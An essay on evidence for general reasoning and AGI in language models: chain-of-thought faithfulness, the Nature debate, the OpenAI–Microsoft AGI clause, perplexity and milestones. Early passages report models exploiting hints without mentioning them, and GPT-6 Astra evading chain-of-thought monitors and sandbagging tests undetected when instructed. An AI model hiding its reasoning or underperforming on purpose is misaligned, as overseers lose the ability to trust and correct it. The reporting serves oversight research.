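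Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. They also trained models on tasks that rewarded wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to exploit the hints more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six kinds of task they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

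This is a serious problem for anyone using the chain of thought as evidence of reasoning. A model could take an answer from a hint, or from memory, and then write a convincing derivation that played no part in finding it. But *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* claims that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation can leave out one influence and still describe others correctly, and people also fail to mention many of the things that influence them.

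A better test is to change the text itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the final answer stays the same after someone inserts a serious mistake, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. The results depend on the model and the task. The J-space experiments suggest one reason. In those experiments, the model depended less on its internal workspace when it wrote out the steps of a mathematical problem. A network can do only so much computation before it produces the next token, so a long problem may force it to keep intermediate results in the text. The chain of thought should therefore be better evidence on problems that a model can't solve without it.

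Reading a model's chain of thought may become less informative as models improve. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability had decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability here is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its chain of thought. The Stack quotes the model's documentation as calling the decrease "substantial". Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected.

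OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade its monitors. It has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped design, which passes activity through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before the model produces each piece of text. The safety experts Fortune spoke to worried mainly that other companies would take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

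This makes written reasoning weaker evidence in tests of reasoning, but Astra's notes during the ARC-AGI-3 games are still evidence against mere recall. If models do more of their reasoning silently, testers will more often need probes and interventions, which require access to the model's network. Anyone can run them on Gemma, but only OpenAI can run them on Astra or give others access to do so.

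### From particular computations to general reasoning

Nobody can say what pattern of internal activity would show general reasoning, the ability to handle problems of any kind. Researchers can look for a planned rhyme because they know what one would be, but each such experiment reveals only a particular computation in a particular task.

Even then, people can describe the same mechanism in different ways. A believer can call the step from Dallas to Texas to Austin reasoning and a sceptic can call it two retrievals in a row, and both are accurate. Whether the system's parts combine correctly on new problems matters more than whether we call the process search or learned rules. Suppose there are 50 states with 20 cities each, and ten possible questions about each state. A system that stored the answers for each city separately would need 10,000 facts. One that stored each city's state and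 each state's answers would need only 1,500, and could answer a question about a city even if nobody had asked it before.

Defenders of internal evidence can reply that no single finding has to be conclusive. Suppose that five independent findings about one system are each 1.5 times as probable if it reasons generally as if it does not. Together they have a likelihood ratio of $1.5^5$, or about 7.6, which would raise a 20% probability of general reasoning to about 65%.

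This is a good reply, but the actual findings are weaker evidence than it suggests. They come from different systems, and we can infer little about Claude from look-ahead in Leela. Many come from one company's tools, and researchers tend to publish the cases in which their tools worked. The findings do refute the claim that a network trained to predict text can only retrieve its answers, without any intermediate steps. But they are all consistent with the sceptical view that language models reason only about familiar kinds of problem.

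Researchers could challenge that sceptic by combining internal evidence with unfamiliar tasks. They could give a model a newly invented game and write down which intermediate conclusions it should reach if it is working out its moves. They would then look for those conclusions in its internal activity, swap one for another, and check whether the next move changed as predicted. Success across many very different games would be hard to explain as retrieval, since neither the games nor the altered conclusions would have been in the training data.

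## Why do researchers disagree about whether the line has been crossed, and who decides?

Researchers can agree on every result so far and still disagree about whether any system has general intelligence. The clearest example is a dispute that began in February 2026, when Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in the *Nature* essay *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current language models do. The four work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. Their critics reject different steps of the argument.

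### The argument in *Nature*

1. A system has general intelligence if its cognitive abilities have enough breadth and depth. Clear cases, such as people, show roughly how much is enough.
2. People judge that other people have general intelligence from their behaviour, without looking inside their heads.
3. The same standard should apply to machines.
4. Language models now behave in ways that people would accept as evidence of general intelligence in one another.
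5. The things that language models lack are not essential to general intelligence.
6. General intelligence explains the models' behaviour better than any rival explanation does.
7. Therefore, current language models have general intelligence.

This is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence if it were true. Such an argument can make its conclusion probable but can't prove it.

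Erika Johnson describes three tiers of evidence in an article for the University of California. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think that leading models have reached the expert tier, and they don't require the superhuman tier because so few people reach it. The case depends mostly on the expert tier, since changing the prompt alone doubled GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test.

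Much of the essay argues that certain features are not essential. The table gives some of the essay's examples, as reported by Johnson and by *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy site Daily Nous.

| Feature that models lack | Why Chen and colleagues call it inessential |
|---|---|
| Freedom from error | People have false memories and biases |
| Mastery of every field | No person has it |
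| A body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
| Goals of its own | An oracle that spoke only when asked could be intelligent |
| Learning from few examples | A chess master who needed ten years plays as well as one who needed one |

The chess example is the weakest. By Chollet's definition, the master who needed less practice is more intelligent, other things being equal, and would probably cope better with an unfamiliar game. Chen and colleagues could reply that models learn slowly only during training, and can often pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt.

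Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, noticed that the essay first defines AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later sets aside tasks that need a body. If controlling a body is a cognitive task, a machine without one doesn't meet the original definition. This is a fair objection to the claim about AGI, but because general reasoning doesn't require a body, it matters little there.

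### The same standard for people and machines

Another critic, Vannacci (2026), objects in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, that Chen and colleagues treat people and machines as comparable black boxes. He argues that intelligence is the only explanation we have for what people do, because nobody fully understands how the human mind works. But engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting tokens, which he thinks is enough to explain their behaviour. He would accept that a system had AGI only if its known mechanism could not fully explain what it did.

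If a system could count as reasoning only when its behaviour had no mechanical explanation, no computer could qualify, because everything a computer does follows from its mechanism. People would also stop counting as intelligent once neuroscientists fully explained the brain. The same behaviour can have both a mechanical explanation and an explanation in terms of reasoning. For example, a chess program takes a queen because of how its circuits work and also because the capture helps it win. "Predicting tokens" describes what developers trained the network to do, but doesn't specify what the network learned to compute to do it.

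The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better version of the objection on Daily Nous. A shopper can normally recognise fruit at a glance, but one who knows that many people are making convincing fakes should look harder. Similarly, when a person passes an exam, we already know they have a human brain and went to school, but when a machine passes, we know that engineers built it to produce good answers.

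Suppose an examiner is 99% sure that an ordinary adult can reason generally, but only 20% sure that a certain machine can. Both then pass a test that a general reasoner is three times as likely to pass as a test-taker who can't reason generally. The examiner should now be 99.7% sure about the adult and 43% sure about the machine. A pass may also be weaker evidence for the machine, which could have memorised far more exam papers. Chen and colleagues are right that machines shouldn't face a higher standard of proof, but the same standard can still give different verdicts on identical answers.

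Maudlin goes further and says that output alone could never justify calling a system intelligent, because a lookup table like Block's could produce the same output. His fruit analogy doesn't support this, since a suspicious shopper can find out whether fruit is real by cutting it open or tasting it. Harder tests can likewise overcome a low starting probability that a system is intelligent, even if none gives certainty.

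### Statistical approximation

The best-known reply is *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, in which Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand on a response they published in *Nature*. They argue that believers mistake an increasingly good statistical approximation of intelligence for intelligence itself. This challenges the claims that the models' behaviour is good evidence and that general intelligence is the best explanation for it.

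The evidence partly supports them. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills, and developers train models on similar questions. They cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate even when key information was missing, which suggests that the models weren't using it. The models also became unstable after small changes to the questions. Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI automation will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but this depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what AI can do.

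Quattrociocchi and colleagues use a 1964 experiment to show that similar behaviour can have different causes. Pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, including ones they had never seen, but nobody concludes that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. This example is a good reason not to infer general intelligence from one skill, but Chen and colleagues infer it from success in many different fields.

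Their most relevant experiment compared how people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, citing the uncertainty, while the models tended to give confident ratings anyway. This is a weakness in the models' judgement, but the researchers found it by examining what the models said, so it is a reason to improve behavioural tests rather than reject them.

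Calling what a model does "approximation" doesn't settle much either, because a program that approximates addition well enough on numbers it has never seen has to do something equivalent to adding. Sceptics often express the underlying worry using the distinction between interpolation (filling gaps between known examples) and extrapolation (going beyond them). In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, another discussion among philosophers, one reader maintained that models only interpolate, and a second answered that the distinction breaks down when data vary in very many ways.

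A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a text has 1,000 independent measurable features, and that each feature of a new text has a 99% chance of falling within the range found in the training data. The chance that all of them do is

$$0.99^{1{,}000} \approx 0.00004$$

or about 1 in 23,000. Nearly every new text would then lie outside the training data in some respect, and handling it would count as extrapolation. That would make extrapolation commonplace, so a sceptic needs to say which kinds of novelty matter.

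### Can a test replace a definition?

The philosopher Edward Feser thinks the argument fails because of how it defines intelligence, whatever the evidence. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) objects that defining intelligence by "cognitive" tasks is circular if cognitive tasks are those that need intelligence. He also finds the definition too broad, since a good imitation of intelligence would meet it. Similarly, a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to show that he has found gold rather than pyrite (fool's gold). Feser regards mathematics and language as products of intelligence, which he defines as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions, and reason logically from one proposition to another.

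No test can show whether a system is intelligent or merely imitating intelligence if the definition of intelligence doesn't distinguish the two. But people often have good tests before they have a good definition. Miners could tell gold from pyrite centuries before anyone knew about atoms, because gold flattens under a hammer while pyrite shatters, and the two leave streaks of different colours on a rough tile. Testing several properties made it hard for a fake to pass, and varied tests of reasoning can work the same way.

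Feser also rejects the inference to the best explanation. He argues that nobody needs to weigh evidence to know that stage magicians only simulate magic, because sleight of hand can't produce real magic. In his view, the same is true of computers, since they respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning.

The sleight-of-hand analogy assumes what it needs to prove. We know a great deal about why sleight of hand can't break the laws of nature, but we don't have comparable knowledge that a neural network can't reason. Sensitivity to form may be enough for one of the abilities on Feser's list, because "All A are B, and all B are C, so all A are C" is valid whatever the letters mean, and a computer can check it. Feser would answer that following the form without grasping the meaning isn't reasoning. The dispute is then about understanding, as it is with Searle's Chinese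 room, and no behaviour could settle it.

### Moving the goalposts

Believers often accuse critics like these of raising the standard for AGI whenever AI systems meet it. Musser writes in the Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the AI field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after every advance. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse believers of the opposite, weakening the meaning of AGI until current systems fit it.

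Sceptics can answer that a test should be dropped once a system passes it without the ability it was meant to measure. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* gives the example of GPT-4, which passed the bar exam for American lawyers by drawing on a huge amount of memorised material, though it lacked the memory and the reliable extended reasoning that legal practice needs. A law graduate who passes usually has both, so an employer can learn more from a graduate's pass than from GPT-4's.

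Sceptics who did not say beforehand what a narrow system could not do need another way to check their claim that a system passed a test by using a shortcut. A reasonable rule is that anyone who drops a test after a system passes it should name the shortcut, then produce a task that requires the same ability but blocks that shortcut. If the system fails the new task, dropping the old test was justified. Otherwise, the original result should stand until someone finds a different shortcut.

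| Test passed | Proposed shortcut | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| World-champion chess (Deep Blue) | A search program built for chess | It could do nothing else of note |
| Turing test (GPT-4.5) | A persona that researchers wrote | Its success rate fell from 73% to 36% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (GPT-6 Astra) | Practice on many similar games | Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI controls the training data |

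The rule can also go against sceptics. In the Finnish experiment, ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own instructions and still passed the Turing test, so the objection about ready-made personas doesn't apply, though the objection that judges asked few hard questions still does. A sceptic who dismisses Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 as practice needs to propose a suitable new task.

Those who believe the line has been crossed should likewise drop a requirement only if they can point to someone who clearly has the ability but lacks the required feature. Henry Molaison is such an example for long-term memory, because he could still reason but could not store new memories. Stephen Hawking is a weaker example for having a body, because he grew up with full use of his and never stopped seeing and hearing. Pointing out that humans also make mistakes is a poor defence of models' false statements unless the mistakes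 are alike. One reader of Daily Nous noted that a human professor can usually say roughly where their own knowledge runs out, whereas language models' mistakes are harder to predict.

### General at which tasks?

Part of this disagreement may arise because the two sides have different tasks in mind. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling a system general means nothing until someone specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to measure success, and what resources the system may use. The system's generality is then its average performance:

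$$\mathcal{G}_\mu(A; B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\Pi(\tau, A; B)\right]$$

Here $A$ is the system and $B$ is its budget of time, computing power and other resources. The task $\tau$ comes from a distribution $\mu$, which gives the probability of each task, and $\Pi$ measures how well the system does on $\tau$.

Suppose a system succeeds at 95% of written tasks and 5% of household tasks. If 90% of the tasks are written, its average is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 86\%$. If 90% are household tasks, the same system averages 14%, and neither mixture is the correct one. Chen and colleagues rely heavily on exams and conversation, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues stress messy work under uncertainty, so they could agree about every task and still reach different verdicts. *Turing cycles*, a blog post replying to the *Nature* essay, similarly describes human-level intelligence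 as a tangle of related abilities, so AI may have reached it in one sense but not in another.

Majumdar also argues that arbitrarily small changes in the mixture of tasks can make a system lose its status as an AGI. Any sharp threshold has this effect. If an AGI must succeed at 95% of tasks and a system succeeds at exactly 95%, adding a few more of the tasks it fails will disqualify it. But a small change in the tasks can change the average score only slightly, which is a good reason to publish the score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and one task in a thousand is replaced, the average can change by at most 0.001.

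His most striking claim is that no computable procedure can certify AGI without ever making a mistake or failing to give an answer. It draws on Rice's theorem, a result from 1951 about what programs can determine about other programs. The usual reasoning goes like this:

1. Suppose a certifier could examine any program and always say correctly whether it was an AGI.
2. Take any program P, and build a system that first runs P and then, if P ever stops, behaves like a known AGI.
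3. This system is an AGI if P stops. If P runs forever, the system never does anything.
4. The certifier could therefore tell whether any program will ever stop, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

The proof shows that no single procedure works for every possible program. A tester may still be able to establish something about a particular program, just as people can see that some one-line programs will stop even though no general method can predict whether programs stop. The proof also depends on unlimited time. With a time limit and a finite list of tasks, a tester could in principle run the system on every task and count the successes.

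The theorem also doesn't rule out good statistical evidence. Suppose testers draw 300 tasks at random from an agreed distribution and a system completes them all. A system that fails 1% of such tasks would complete all 300 only 4.9% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the system's failure rate is below 1%. They would know much less about tasks outside that distribution, and those tasks matter most for general reasoning.

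### "AGI has arrived"

The two most prominent claims about AGI in September 2026 lacked a definition, a test and a standard of evidence, as the AGI Society pointed out on 10 September. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived." Both men also have an interest in the answer, since Brockman's company sells Astra and Huang's sells the chips AI systems run on.

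The Society compared Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests, from Turing's game to the ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage, which Marcus cited in his response to Huang. It noted that no test of AGI is generally accepted and that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. For the Turing and Lovelace tests, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The Society also distinguished Astra from the unreleased model that produced OpenAI's proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Astra only helped to formalise and check that proof, so crediting it with the discovery would combine the abilities of two systems.

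OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages aren't on a common scale, but they show that a system can score very high on one benchmark without doing so on others. Whether that disqualifies Astra depends on the definition used, and Brockman and Huang didn't give one.

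The experts Musser interviewed disagreed in several ways. Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived years ago, and he and Peter Norvig said so in a 2023 essay. He separates generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. On this view, Astra's predecessors were already AGI, and Astra is a better one.

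Joscha Bach, who helped to found AGI research, thinks that current systems are not yet general. He says a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet, because it would be more compact than people and would learn better from far less reading. People fail that standard too, so it can't be a test of human-like generality. A reader of Leiter Reports suggested a fairer comparison, in which a machine must match a person using the same amount of energy and space. That would be a reasonable test of efficiency, but a system could reason generally and still fail it by using far more energy or space than a person.

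Ben Goertzel, another founder of the field, has used Astra and told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. His experience is some evidence about its creativity, but matching an expert AI researcher hardly counts against a system, since most people couldn't do it.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

No one has the authority to decide whether an AI system has crossed the line. When astronomers disagreed about whether Pluto was a planet, the International Astronomical Union settled the use of the word by voting on a definition in 2006. AI has no equivalent body, though for several years a contract gave one company something close to that role.

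In 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which was too vague for a contract. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement set a financial threshold instead: OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

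That figure is more precise, but it measures commercial success, and people can still dispute what "could generate" means. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare it too early. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, so neither could judge impartially.

OpenAI (2025) announced in October that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted until AGI, and OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments continued until the panel confirmed it. Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end with the panel's verdict or in 2030, whichever came first, but its rights to models and products now ran until 2032, even after AGI. A panel was fairer than leaving the decision to OpenAI, but the announcement didn't name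 its members or say what definition they would use, and their independence would not have helped them decide between Chen and Marcus.

OpenAI and Microsoft then removed most of the contractual reason to decide whether AGI had been reached. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April 2026, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI's payments continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported that it had been removed. So when Brockman said in September that AGI was here, no payment or right in the published terms depended on his opinion.

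### Perplexity as a common measure

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring progress without having to decide what counts as AGI. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* sets out his case for using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare developers' models and to set shared limits on development. Its logarithm is the average

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

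where $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 40%. Its log-perplexity is

$$-\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\ln 0.5 + \ln 0.25 + \ln 0.8 + \ln 0.4\right) \approx 0.80$$

The perplexity is $e^{0.80}$, or about 2.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of zero.

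OpenAI measures its models on a part of its own code that it keeps out of their training data.

| Model | Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | Further abilities that nobody can yet name |

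If the logarithms are natural, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Remarkably, this small change accompanied the step from chatting to solving open problems. But OpenAI matched the abilities to the numbers afterwards, and Pachocki admits that nobody could have known in advance that the abilities would appear at those points.

He also names several difficulties. Developers use different data, so their numbers may not be comparable. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It doesn't capture gains made outside the main training, including the large gains from reasoning at length. Nobody knows how low perplexity can go, because some text is unpredictable.

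Differences in how models split text into tokens make comparisons even harder. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total surprisal of 800 nats. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.64. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-4 and the mathematics model, though neither model is better. Dividing by the number of characters instead would correct for the difference in tokens, but not for differences in training data.

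PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief thinks the companies' scores can't be compared directly, and that Google DeepMind researchers pointed out that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the proposal the most important thing the company had published in a while. Other companies' figures aren't available.

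Perplexity could be useful for pacing development, especially if companies can agree on a common dataset, but it is much less useful for recognising general reasoning. It can rank models built in similar ways, but no particular score marks where reasoning begins, and a model can predict text well partly by remembering similar text. A limit on perplexity alone would also encourage developers to seek improvements it doesn't measure, such as more training in reasoning after the main training.

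### Milestones instead of AGI

Ajeya Cotra took up the subject in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, after the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 basically met OpenAI's definition of AGI. She and others disagreed, but in *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers the whole debate unproductive. She proposes a different milestone that would plainly matter, a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without people. She thinks this is plausible within five to ten years.

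Whether a self-sufficient population of AI systems exists depends much less on the meaning of a word. The population would have to keep power stations running, make computer chips and repair its own machines. The milestone also reflects what worries many people about AGI, since such systems would no longer need human cooperation. As a test of reasoning, though, it is too strict, because an excellent reasoner without robots would fail it, and too loose, because bacteria survive, reproduce and grow without people and don't reason at all. AI systems would almost certainly need to reason to run a chip factory, but then their ability to run the factory would be the evidence of reasoning, rather than their self-sufficiency.

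Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, would largely drop the term AGI. She thinks it was useful for describing the direction of progress when AI was far weaker, because people didn't need to agree on exactly what would qualify. Now some people think current systems qualify and others think they are nowhere near, so the term is no longer a useful guide to what to expect. She thinks "superintelligence", meaning AI far smarter than people at most or all things, is still distant enough to describe a direction, but that vivid, concrete milestones are better than either word.

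This is a strong case against using AGI as a target for companies or a trigger in contracts, as Microsoft and OpenAI seem to have found, but a weaker one against asking whether a system is general. Developers can build a narrow system to reach an announced milestone, as they did for chess. A government that wants to know whether AI can run a power station should test exactly that, but anyone who wants to know how a system will handle an unforeseen emergency still needs evidence of general reasoning.

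Milestones may also fail to make people act. In a 2017 essay quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that there would be no fire alarm for AGI. He started from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm's main function is to make it socially acceptable to leave, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. People often react more readily to an alarm than to smoke, even though smoke is better evidence of a fire.

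He expected no event to do this for AGI before it was too late to help much. He argued that experts can't be relied on to sound the alarm, because even people about to make a breakthrough may think it is far away. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. He also thought people would explain away each new AI result and keep waiting for a clearer sign.

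The record so far mostly supports Yudkowsky. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that the popular version of the Turing test "went whooshing by" while daily life carried on much as before. In September 2026 two of the industry's most powerful people said that AGI had arrived, and well-informed people disagreed about whether it had come years earlier or not at all. But his argument concerns alarms that events might set off by themselves. Developers could still create an alarm by agreeing beforehand on a measurement that would oblige them all to stop and check. Pachocki's proposal would do this if other companies accepted it, but he has not yet suggested a number for the first limit.
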